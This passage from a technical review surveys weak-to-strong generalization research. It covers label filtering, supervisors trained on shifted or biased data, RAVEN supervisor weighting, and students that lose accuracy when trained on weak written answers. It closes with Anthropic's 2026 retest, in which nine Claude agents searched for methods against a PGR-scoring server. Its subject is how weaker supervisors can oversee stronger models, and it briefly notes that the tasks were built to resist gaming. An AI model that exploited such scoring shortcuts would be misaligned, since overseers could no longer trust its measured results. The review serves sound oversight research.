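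The researchers call a result "near-lossless" when a statistical test finds no significant difference from training on correct labels. By that standard, filtering matched or beat correct labels in 13 of 20 settings, five of which paired a model with itself. The lack of a significant difference does not show that the two methods are equal. In mathematics, filtered labels scored 0.8 to 1.0 points below correct labels in all four settings, yet two of the four count as near-lossless. In chess, the larger OLMo2 students recovered only 76% to 78% of the benefit of correct labels.

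The ceiling is also lower than it could be, because the researchers limited its correct labels to the number of weak labels the filter kept. The largest Qwen3 student scored 43.6% when trained on the filtered puzzles with correct moves and 39.9% when trained on other puzzles with correct moves, so most of its advantage over the ceiling came from the choice of puzzles. The filter favored easier puzzles, but when the researchers matched that difficulty without filtering out wrong labels, only the smaller students improved.

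The new filter's advantage over simpler filters is smaller than its advantage over random labels. One simpler filter gives the supervisor five worked examples and keeps the answers the supervisor is most confident about. On multiple choice with Qwen3, the new filter beat the best simpler method by at most 0.6 points, and it lost by 0.2 points for the smallest student. With OLMo2, its advantage was 0.5 to 2.5 points. The main comparisons do not include the confidence loss.

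The chess experiments also tested bootstrapping, in which each student supervises a larger one. With unfiltered labels, a chain of Qwen3 models raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter student, 0.5 for the 8-billion and 1.0 for the 14-billion. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that bootstrapping helps in chess, though OpenAI saw the clearest benefit with large students. With filtered labels, the chain raised the largest student's score from 44.1% to 48.2%.

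### Repeated runs and outside tests

The four methods differ considerably in how much evidence supports them.

| Method | Model pairs | Test datasets | Runs per result | Rerun in another of the four papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (Yao and colleagues) | 12 | 2 | 3 | Yes, on 2 pairs and 3 datasets |
| Selective labels (*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*) | 2 | 3 | 1 reported | No |
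| Boosting, Pythia models (*EnsemW2S*) | 15 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Trust filtering (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | 12, including 3 of a model with itself | 7 | No repeats mentioned in the main text | No |

The significance tests for trust filtering compare two students question by question. They account for chance in the choice of test questions, but not for how much either student's score might change if it were retrained with another seed. That uncertainty matters most for differences of a point or less, such as those between the new filter and the simpler ones on Qwen3, and much less for the 6.2-point gain over random labels with the largest OLMo2 student.

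Reverse KL is the only one of the four with both repeated runs and an outside test, but its gains are among the smallest. The closest to an outside test of boosting is a baseline from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who kept only the labels on which two supervisors agreed. Compared with random labels, this helped all three OLMo2 students on multiple choice, by 0.2 to 2.0 points, but it lowered the accuracy of the three largest Qwen3 students by about a point. The baseline uses no reweighting or voting, so it is weak evidence about boosting itself.

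The size of each improvement also depends on how well the team tuned its baselines. The Tongyi team used OpenAI's default settings, which OpenAI had not tuned for Qwen-14B, while Anthropic's researchers retuned the baselines for their own comparison in 2026.

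## Weak supervisors trained on different or biased data

In the original experiment, the supervisor and the student trained on two halves of the same dataset. The supervisor was weak because it was small, but it labeled the same kind of examples it had learned from. Human supervisors often have to label less familiar examples. Jeon and colleagues describe a radiologist who misreads scans from an unfamiliar machine, or mislabels a disease that rarely appears in their practice. A supervisor can also learn from biased data, such as medical records that come mostly from one group of patients. In both cases, the supervisor's mistakes tend to be concentrated in particular kinds of examples, which makes them harder for a student to overcome.

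### Scattered and systematic errors

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 product reviews as positive or negative and gets 200 wrong. If its errors are scattered, every label has a 20% chance of being wrong, whatever the review contains. If its errors are systematic, they might all come from one bad rule, such as labeling any review that mentions a refund as negative. Say 200 reviews mention a refund, all from customers pleased to have received one quickly. A very simple student, working like EleutherAI's nearest-neighbor probe, might give each review the label most common among 25 similar ones.

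| | Scattered errors | Errors tied to refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 200 refund reviews | About 40 | 200 |
| Wrong labels among the other 800 | About 160 | 0 |
| Chance that the majority of 25 similar refund reviews is right | 99.96% | 0% |
| Student's accuracy on all 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

More labels help the student when the supervisor's errors are scattered, but they only reinforce the bad rule when the errors are systematic. A real student also has knowledge from pretraining that may counteract the rule, but the labels don't help it do so. The number of systematic errors also depends on the mix of examples. If 400 of the 1,000 reviews were happy refund reviews, the supervisor with systematic errors would get 400 wrong, while the one with scattered errors would still get about 200 wrong.

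Burns and colleagues produced the same contrast with real language data in 2023. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that a medium-sized model in the GPT-4 series computes for SciQ questions. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student did little better than its supervisors, and it agreed with them more often than the supervisors were right. When the researchers instead trained the student on labels of the same accuracy, made by flipping correct answers at random, it became far more accurate than its labels. They also added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student trained on these labels recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which means it removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

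They repeated the comparison on other text datasets with several patterns of error, each matching the real supervisor's error rate. PGR varied widely between patterns. Students quickly learned the errors when the longest questions were mislabeled, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

Li and Cai's theory of inherited errors leads to the same contrast. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

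### Supervisors that learned from other images

Jeon and colleagues separate three sets of data that the original design drew from one distribution:

- **Source data**, with correct labels, on which the supervisor trains.
- **Tuning data**, which the supervisor labels and the student trains on.
- **Target data**, on which the researchers test all the models.

In their experiments, the tuning and target data match, but the source data differ from both. The student and the ceiling model both train on the tuning data.

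They started with the image experiment from the 2023 paper. AlexNet, trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, supervised a newer vision model called DINO. Without a shift, PGR was 74%. The researchers then corrupted the tuning and target photographs in 19 different ways, such as blur, fog and digital noise. PGR dropped to 44% for altered color saturation and 10% for JPEG compression, and in six of the 19 cases the student ended up below its supervisor. When they retrained AlexNet's output layer first, this happened in 14 cases. The paper's headline count of 11 comes from averaging the two versions. (One of the 14 looks like an error, since the fog student's reported accuracy is slightly above its supervisor's. Without it, the counts would be 13 and 10.)

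This test does not separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of inaccurate labels. AlexNet classified 56% of the clean photographs correctly but only about 5% of those with the worst noise. A supervisor that inaccurate might fail to teach the student even if it had trained on similar images.

Three datasets have more natural shifts, without the most extreme cases. The supervisor labels wildlife photographs from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17), or satellite images from a different period (FMoW). The supervisor is again AlexNet, and the student is a larger DINO model with only the final classifier trainable. The figures are averages over ten runs.

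| Dataset | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61% |
| iWildCam | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% | 2% |
| FMoW | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | −1% |

The student beat its supervisor by 12 points on ImageNet but by 3 points or less on the three shifted datasets, and on FMoW it did slightly worse than its supervisor. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the experiment didn't include unshifted versions of those three datasets. But the Camelyon17 supervisor was more accurate than the ImageNet one and its student still gained only about a point, so low supervisor accuracy can't fully explain the smaller gains.

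### A smaller effect in language

The language results are less dramatic. One task was to predict the rating of an Amazon review. In the shifted version, the tuning and target reviews came from reviewers who were not in the source data. The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for the two model pairs that Jeon and colleagues tested both with and without the shift.

| Pair | Shift | Supervisor | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR |
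|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, 8B | No | 69.7% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 31% |
| Llama 1B, 8B | Yes | 68.2% | 68.6% | 72.2% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 7B | No | 67.7% | 68.6% | 69.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 7B | Yes | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.8% | 30% |

PGR fell by about 20 points in both pairs because the gap between supervisor and ceiling more than doubled. The Llama student's lead over its supervisor stayed about the same (0.5 points without the shift and 0.4 with it), and the Qwen student's lead grew from 0.9 to 1.4. The two conditions are not directly comparable, because the shifted runs also used more tuning data, which could have raised both the students' scores and the ceilings.

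The shift made almost no difference on preferences between chatbot responses. A Qwen2.5 0.5B supervisor trained to judge helpfulness chose the more harmless of two responses, and a 7B student trained on its choices. PGR was 22%, compared with 23% when the supervisor had been trained to judge harmlessness. The shifted run again had more data, about three times as much.

Jeon and colleagues also applied a supervisor trained on Indian medical exam questions to American ones, but it scored 25.7%, about chance for four options. The ceiling with a 7B student was only 27.6%, so that result is not very informative.

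No naive student finished below its supervisor in any of the shifted language tests. The clear failures all come from images.

The confidence loss raised average PGR on the three naturally shifted image datasets only from 1.8% to 2.8%, and it did worse than naive fine-tuning in four of the five shifted text-classification tests.

### Learning which supervisor to trust

Supervisors that perform equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. On iWildCam, AlexNets were about equally accurate on images like those they were trained on, but their accuracy on images from new locations had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. Jeon and colleagues address this with RAVEN, a method that uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each.

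1. Train several supervisors, usually three, on the source data with different seeds.
2. Find the "easy" tuning examples, on which all the supervisors give the same answer.
3. Train the student on these examples for the first 10% to 50% of training, with equal weight on each supervisor.
4. Continue with all the tuning examples. For each one, the label is the weighted average of the supervisors' predictions.
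5. After each batch, adjust both the student and the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and the combined labels. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Adjusting the weights favors supervisors whose labels match the student's predictions. If the student gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, a supervisor that confidently answers "cat" contributes a loss of −log 0.8 = 0.22, and one that answers "dog" contributes −log 0.1 = 2.30. Moving weight to the first supervisor therefore lowers the total loss. This is risky early in training, when the student's predictions are still unreliable and the weights could shift toward whichever supervisor happens to match them. The easy examples are meant to prevent that.

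The table compares PGR for one supervisor, three supervisors with equal weights, and three with learned weights.

| Task | One supervisor | Equal weights | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 61% | 62% | 66% |
| Three shifted image datasets, average | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Amazon reviews, Llama 8B student | 11% | 7% | 75% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen2.5 7B student | 30% | 29% | 86% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen2.5 14B student | 50% | 45% | 54% |
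| Helpfulness to harmlessness | 22% | 41% | 59% |
| Summary quality to human-like replies | 41% | 42% | 50% |

RAVEN had the highest PGR in every row. The paper reports a 55% improvement over equal weights on shifted images, but this is relative. The absolute gain is about 6 points of PGR, or 2 points of accuracy, and most of the gap between supervisor and ceiling remains. The two gains on reviews are large in PGR because the supervisor and ceiling are only about 4 points of accuracy apart, and each is a gain of about 2.5 points of accuracy.

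On the shifted image datasets, more than half of the improvement came from having three supervisors. Learned weights without the easy examples raised PGR from 10% to 14%, and adding the easy examples raised it to 16%. RAVEN therefore did about as well as training on the single best supervisor, which gave 15% but required the researchers to identify that supervisor using correct answers. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, only two of 19 students trained with RAVEN did worse than their supervisors, but PGR was about 5% or less for 15 of the other 17.

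The method works best when the supervisors make different mistakes. Its theoretical justification assumes that their combined predictions resemble those of the best supervisor. If all three had learned the refund rule, they would agree on the refund reviews, and the method would treat those reviews as easy. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that different seeds may not reproduce the variety of human annotators. When they instead trained the supervisors on data from different cameras, hospitals or periods, RAVEN's average PGR was 10%, compared with −2% for naive fine-tuning.

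A user with correct labels from a related dataset could instead use the trust filter from Uzunoğlu and colleagues. When the supervisor was a Qwen3 model and both datasets had multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels the filter kept were correct. The filter became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### When the background gives away the answer

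A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can do well by relying on the background, but it can then misclassify a cow on sand. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied what happens when the supervisor's data, the student's data or both contain such a pattern.

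One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. In the biased training set, only 240 of 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. These mismatched pictures are the minority group. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on this training set and 50% on a balanced test set.

The condition that Liu and colleagues derive depends on the minority group's share of the supervisor's data (ℓ), the student's data (u) and the test data (t). With enough weak labels, the student always beats its supervisor when ℓ and u are equal. When they differ, the gain tends to shrink with (u − ℓ)² and can become negative. Their theory covers a simplified regression problem. In the case where supervisor and student represent the groups in unrelated ways, and weak labels are plentiful, the result reduces to

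gain ∝ G₀ + M · [(t − ℓ)² − (u − ℓ)²]

Here G₀ is the gain without spurious correlation, and M measures how sharply the supervisor's features separate the two groups. In the table, G₀ = 1, M = 20 and the test set is balanced (t = 0.5).

| Minority share in supervisor's data | Minority share in student's data | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 10% | −0.6 |
| 5% | 5% | 5.05 |
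| 5% | 50% | 1.0 |

Surprisingly, balancing the student's data makes the student worse in the last two rows. A supervisor that has rarely seen a waterbird on land labels such pictures badly, and balanced data contain many more of them. The large gain in the third row partly reflects how poorly the biased supervisor does on a balanced test. If the supervisor and student represent the groups in similar ways, the best group proportions for the student's data can differ from those in the supervisor's data.

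Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets with ten pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models, training only the final classifier. When the supervisor's data were balanced, raising the minority share in the student's data from zero increased the gain in 36 of 40 combinations of pair and dataset. When the supervisor's data were biased, raising the minority share in the student's data to 50% reduced the gain in 32 of 40. The combinations overlap, so they are not 40 independent tests, but the direction is consistent. When the supervisor's and student's data were equally biased, the average gain was positive on all four datasets.

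Matching the supervisor's bias can leave the student with unequal error across groups, which average accuracy may not show. In the same theory, when the supervisor and student represent the groups in unrelated ways, balanced student data make the student's error equal for both groups, even if the supervisor is biased. A developer might accept lower average accuracy in exchange for equal error.

### Retraining on confident examples

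The remedy from Liu and colleagues doesn't require anyone to know which examples belong to the minority group. After ordinary training on the weak labels, they keep the examples on which the student is most confident, typically a fifth to four fifths of them. They then retrain the student on the weak labels of those examples with a more forgiving loss, called generalized cross-entropy:

L = (1 − g^q) / q

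where g is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For a yes-or-no question on which the student gives the weak label a probability of only 0.1, the pull toward that label is 0.90 under cross-entropy and 0.18 with q = 0.7.

When the supervisor is biased and the student's data are balanced, the confident examples come almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all their weak labels are correct. Selecting them brings the student's data closer to the supervisor's mix, which should help, according to the theory.

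The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 tests. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% on a dataset of faces to 12% on ImageNet-9, which pairs objects with misleading backgrounds. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms. The researchers tried up to 14 combinations of settings. Where they needed a validation set to choose among them, they took it from the balanced test data, which someone with only weak labels would not have.

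They also compared the method with the confidence loss on Waterbirds. With a biased supervisor and balanced student data, the new method improved average accuracy by 7.7%, while the confidence loss improved it by about 1.8%. But in the worst group, the new method improved accuracy by 32% and the confidence loss improved it by about 29%. The confidence loss can evidently counter some systematic errors, at least in this dataset.

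All of these experiments use images. Nobody has yet shown that the same condition on group shares holds when a language model learns from another language model's labels.

### Testing language models on unfamiliar preferences

In another kind of shift, the supervisor and student train on the same data and only the test data differs, as in some test splits of Anthropic's 2026 testbeds. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset of human preferences and tested them on others about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. They used six datasets, a Llama pair (1B and 8B) and a Qwen3 pair (1.7B and 8B), with three seeds per result.

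Le and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging for the basic effect, though their paper emphasizes how poorly the gains transfer. Naive students beat their supervisors in 9 of 12 tests on the original datasets and in 22 of 24 tests on new ones. Their average lead was 1.2 points on the original datasets and 2.4 on the new ones. They were 1.0 point below the ceiling on the original datasets and 6.4 points below it on the new ones, but only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points came from the weak labels. The rest remained when the student trained on correct labels from the original dataset, so most of the gap came from training on one dataset and testing on another.

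The confidence loss left the gap on new datasets almost unchanged, at 6.3 points. Le and colleagues reduced it to 5.5 with a penalty that keeps the student's last-layer activations close to those of the pretrained model. This supports EleutherAI's idea that staying near the pretrained state might help, although EleutherAI's own attempts to use it had failed.

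## Students that lose accuracy when trained on weak labels

In most of the experiments so far, the student chose between fixed answers, and the researchers compared its score with its supervisor's. In *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) instead trained students on written answers and compared each student with the same model before training. Naive fine-tuning usually made the students less accurate, which seems to contradict the replications.

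### Chatbots taught by smaller models

The students were GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI had already trained both to follow instructions, unlike the base models in the 2023 paper. In most tasks the supervisors were small open models: Falcon-7B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and a small version of Gemma.

- **Persona.** The supervisors answered 100 general questions in the style of a pirate. The student had to learn the style without losing accuracy.
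- **Explanation.** The supervisors explained science topics through analogies.
- **Mathematics.** The supervisors, first fine-tuned on correct solutions, solved problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).
- **Biographies.** A GPT model wrote short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs and then inserted factual errors. The student had to learn to write about women more often.

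GPT-4o graded the persona and explanation answers separately for content and style, to distinguish what the supervisor can usefully teach from what it gets wrong. For example, when asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in a good pirate voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

### Scores before and after training

The biography task has exact scores before and after training. The last column gives the share of the student's fictional stories that were about a woman.

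| Student | Training data | Accuracy (0 to 10) | Stories about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 8.97 | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Biographies with errors | 7.80 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Rewritten biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 8.76 | 92% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Biographies with errors | 6.81 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Rewritten biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

The students lost 1.2 and 2.0 points of accuracy after training on the flawed biographies. But this is the least natural of the four tests, because the errors were deliberate. The accuracy questions were also about the 52 women whose false biographies the students had just learned, so the scores partly measure memorization. In the grid of 12 model pairs, students also copied much more on training questions than on new ones.

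The persona task used 100 new questions each from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval (general requests). Naive fine-tuning substantially lowered the content score on both sets, and the drop was larger with less capable supervisors. In mathematics, GPT-3.5-Turbo did not improve with any of the three supervisors on either dataset, and it often became much less accurate.

The content score also reflected helpfulness, depth and level of detail, so a student can lose points without making more factual errors, just by copying its supervisor's short answers. After training on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a question about how porcupines attack with one sentence in pirate style, repeating the myth that they shoot their quills. The answer scored 3.15 for content and 8.25 for style.

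### Rewriting the weak answers

Somerstep and colleagues propose that the student rewrite the weak answers before training on them. For each training question, the student, before fine-tuning, receives a few other questions with the supervisor's answers (five in the persona task, three for GSM8K and two for MATH) and writes its own answer. The researchers then fine-tune the student on these answers. On the Billy the Kid question, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the pirate voice and correctly named Paul Newman.

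EleutherAI's strong-to-strong training also used the student's own labels, but only after the student had trained on the weak ones. Here the student relabels the data before it can learn the supervisor's mistakes.

In the persona task, students trained on rewritten answers scored close to or above the untrained models on content. In mathematics, training on rewritten answers raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy above its untrained level, but the gains for GPT-4o-mini were limited.

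The biographies needed a different version of the method. When the student inferred the values behind the flawed biographies, it picked up harmful ones, because the errors misrepresented the women's achievements. The researchers instead asked it to improve each text. This restored average accuracy but did not remove every error. One flawed biography described the aerospace engineer Judith Love Cohen as a marine biologist who helped save the crew of a ship called Arctic Explorer 13. The rewritten version corrected her profession but still mentioned the ship, which never existed.

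### Substitutes for OpenAI's methods

The researchers also tried two methods based on the 2023 paper. For bootstrapping, they trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on the supervisor's answers, then trained GPT-4o-mini on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. They could not run the confidence loss because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to the weights or allow a custom loss. Instead, they included each question twice in the training data, once with the supervisor's answer and once with the student's own. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores on the persona task, averaged over the four supervisors.

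| Training method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten answers | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Through GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Data doubling | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

With bootstrapping, the student learned the pirate style but scored low on content. The intermediate model had probably learned many of the supervisor's errors before it passed its answers on. Data doubling produced good content but little of the style.

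Data doubling is weak evidence about the real confidence loss. The low style scores suggest that the student's own answers were in its ordinary voice, so half the data trained it not to use pirate style. The confidence loss instead uses the student's current prediction, which changes as the student learns the task.

### How training can help and then hurt

Somerstep and colleagues also analyze naive fine-tuning in a simplified regression problem. There, the trained student is on average a blend of two models:

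trained student = γ · supervisor + (1 − γ) · untrained student

The weight γ is between 0 and 1, and it is larger when training moves the student further from its starting point. With plenty of weak labels, the student's squared error is

γ² · W + (1 − γ)² · U + 2γ(1 − γ) · C

where W is the supervisor's squared error, U is the untrained student's, and C measures how much their errors point in the same direction. The table uses invented values of W = 1, U = 0.5 and C = 0.25.

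| γ | Student's squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 1 (full imitation) | 1.00 |

The paper's theoretical objection to naive fine-tuning is that the error never reaches zero. But under the same formula, light training can improve the student. At γ = 0.75, the student is still better than its supervisor, though worse than before training.

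*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence in another theoretical setting. When data are plentiful, the student corrects the supervisor's labels early in training, but overtraining can later reduce its performance.

### The limits of rewriting

Rewriting also has a theoretical weakness, according to *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same research group. The paper models the student as a mixture of "concepts", such as an ordinary assistant and a pirate. The weak examples in the prompt help the student infer which concept to use. If it sometimes infers the wrong one, some of the rewritten answers will reflect that concept, and collecting more answers doesn't help.

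Suppose the odds are initially 99 to 1 that the student answers in its ordinary voice, and each pirate example multiplies the odds of the pirate voice by 3. After five examples, the odds are 243 to 99 in favor of the pirate voice, so about 29% of the rewritten answers will still be in the ordinary voice. After ten, about 0.2% will be. This is consistent with the proof in the 2024 paper that the error from choosing the wrong concept shrinks exponentially as the number of examples in each prompt grows. The follow-up shows that some error remains when that number is fixed.

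The same weakness appeared in the follow-up's persona test with GPT-4o-mini, where rewriting preserved accuracy but transferred the style only partly. A variant in the 2024 paper reduces this problem by having the student describe the supervisor's style in one sentence before answering in that style.

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5-Turbo did better when trained on rewritten answers than on weak ones, but worse than when trained on GPT-4o's answers. The gap between the rewritten and GPT-4o answers is hard to interpret because GPT-4o also judged the results, and its answers are not the same as the correct labels that normally define the strong ceiling.

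Somerstep and colleagues propose an alternative procedure that, under their assumptions, approaches the correct answers as the amount of data grows. In the persona test, they grouped the strong model's answers into clusters, found the cluster most similar to the weak answers, and trained the student on it. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, but they assumed for this test that the strong model already produced both kinds of answer. They call the procedure idealized and say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

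### A positive PGR for a student that got worse

The supervisors' solutions in the mathematics task came from *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024). In that paper's own experiments, the student was Llama 2 70B, a base model. The table shows its accuracy on 1,319 GSM8K test problems with Gemma 2B as the supervisor.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 25.17% |
| Student after naive fine-tuning | 29.04% |
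| Untrained student, prompted with four of the supervisor's solutions | 56.48% |

If the strong ceiling is 70%, a round number assumed for this example, then

PGR = (29.04 − 25.17) / (70 − 25.17) = 3.87 / 44.83 ≈ 0.09

PGR would be positive for any ceiling above the supervisor's score. By that measure, the student gained a little from weak training. Yet the same model scored 27 points higher when it was simply prompted, which corresponds to a PGR of 0.70 without any training. Measuring the gain from the prompted score instead gives

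(29.04 − 56.48) / (70 − 56.48) = −27.44 / 13.52 ≈ −2.0

With this ceiling, naive fine-tuning cost the student about twice as much accuracy as training on correct solutions would have added.

The result depends on how the researchers prompt the untrained student. Yang and colleagues report that its zero-shot accuracy, with no examples in the prompt, was significantly lower than 56.48%. Better-chosen examples raised its accuracy to 64.06%. A study that reports an untrained baseline also needs to report the prompt.

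A new method's apparent gain also depends on the baseline. Yang and colleagues trained the student only on problems where its prompted answer matched the supervisor's. The best resulting student scored 60.12%, 31 points above naive fine-tuning but less than 4 above prompting. With the better examples, training added only 0.7 points to the prompted score.

Prompting did not always give higher accuracy than training. On OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems, Llama 3 70B scored 12.5% after training on solutions from a smaller chat model and 8.6% when prompted with them. The test had only 313 questions, so the difference is 12 answers.

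### What explains the conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Claim (a) is that students beat their supervisors, and a student can do that while scoring lower than it did before training on weak labels. On TruthfulQA, the supervisors' content scores ranged from roughly 2.5 to 4.5, and the bootstrapped students scored between 2.9 and 5.3. These students were probably about as good as their supervisors, or slightly better, even though their own scores had fallen.

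Yang and colleagues report one student that scored below its supervisor on MATH, at 10.0% against 11.6%. The difference is eight answers on 500 questions, which could easily be chance.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization "has only truly occurred" if the student does better than it did before training on the weak labels. They write that Burns and colleagues' 2023 paper did not make this comparison, although it did report that some chess students would have done better without fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2026 retest included a zero-shot baseline. The stricter standard makes sense for a developer deciding whether to train a model at all, but accuracy alone isn't enough to decide when the labels also convey what the user wants. In the persona task, for example, the untrained student gave better answers but in the wrong style.

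Some replications pass the stricter test. In the grid of 12 pairs, students finished well above their initial accuracy, but that result excludes supervisors that were less accurate than the untrained students. A similar gap could explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy, since both were already far more accurate than their supervisors.

The supervisor's lower accuracy can't fully explain these losses, though. In the trust-filtering experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a student improved on multiple-choice questions by training on unfiltered labels from a far less accurate supervisor.

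Weak labels may do more harm when they are written solutions rather than multiple-choice answers, because a wrong solution also trains the student on faulty steps and poor explanations. The confidence loss is designed for a fixed set of answers, so it can't readily be used to prevent this. But written solutions don't always cause harm, since unfiltered weak labels also improved a student's score on competition mathematics in the trust-filtering experiments.

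Students can lose accuracy even without prior instruction tuning. Llama 2 70B was a base model, and it still did much worse after training on weak labels than when prompted. Instruction tuning may make a loss more likely because the student starts with more accuracy to lose. The training procedure may also matter. Burns and colleagues stopped training when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked, but Somerstep and colleagues (2024) could not do this because they used no validation data.

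None of these studies changes one factor at a time. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the same student on the same questions, one with only the supervisor's final answers and the other with its full solutions, and compare both copies' scores with the untrained student's.

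## Anthropic's 2026 retest and automated search for better methods

Anthropic's 2026 study returned to questions with two possible answers, so its scores are easier to compare with the original results than scores for written solutions are. Wen and colleagues first tuned several older methods by hand on a new model pair, then gave the same problem to a team of AI agents that could invent their own methods. On chat data, the best hand-tuned method reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97.

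### Three new testbeds

The weak supervisor is Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student is Qwen3-4B-Base, both from Alibaba. The student has about eight times as many parameters and is from a later generation. Anthropic chose the pair because the gap between the models is wide, the supervisor does better than chance on all three tasks, and both models are small enough for quick experiments. One fine-tuning run takes less than two hours.

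In the first task, the model decides which of two chatbot responses is better. In the other two, it decides whether a solution to a math or programming problem is correct. Each task has separate training data for the supervisor and the student, and two test sets. One test set resembles the training data and the other comes from a different source or a harder level.

| Task | Training data and similar test questions | Less familiar test questions |
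|---|---|---|
| Chat preference | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Math verification | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Code verification | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The chat PGR covers both kinds of test question, which is less demanding than it may seem. The ceiling model is trained on the same questions as the student and takes the same unfamiliar test. If both lose accuracy on it, as in the tests by Le and colleagues, much of the loss cancels out in PGR.

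Wen and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from the data. They made sure a model could not solve the tasks just by remembering its pretraining text, and they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level so difficulty alone gave no clue to the answer. Chat was still harder to game than math or code, so the team used chat for the search and kept math and code to test whether the discovered methods worked elsewhere.

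### Seven days of manual tuning

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers:

- **Training on weak labels.** This is the basic method from 2023.
- **Training on confident weak labels.** The student trains only on examples where the supervisor is relatively sure of its answer.
- **Unsupervised elicitation.** The training signal comes from the strong model's own zero-shot answers instead of the supervisor's labels.
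- **Critic training.** Reinforcement learning trains the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge the examples. This is closer to scalable oversight.

They also measured how well the student did with no training, using a prompt Anthropic had already optimized for its base models. Somerstep and colleagues had called for this comparison with the untrained model.

Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, and the best of the four tuned methods reached 0.23 on chat. That method was apparently training directly on weak labels, since Wen and colleagues' captions describe the same point on their charts as both the strongest human baseline and their version of the 2023 method.

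A PGR of 0.23 is positive but small, which agrees with the original findings for chat preferences, where OpenAI's reward models recovered about 10% of the gap under naive fine-tuning. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because OpenAI's models scored each response separately, while the Qwen student sees both responses and chooses between them. But weak labels again recovered little of the gap on this task, even with different models, public data and a week of tuning.

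None of the four methods uses the confidence loss, so the retest provides no evidence about claim (c). With only one model pair, it does not test claim (d) either.

### Nine agents and one score

For the search, the team ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in parallel. Each agent had an isolated workspace with tools for training models and the code for the baselines. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. Their workspaces did not contain the correct answers, so to test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR.

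Each agent also started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, the best chat PGR was 0.97. The search cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

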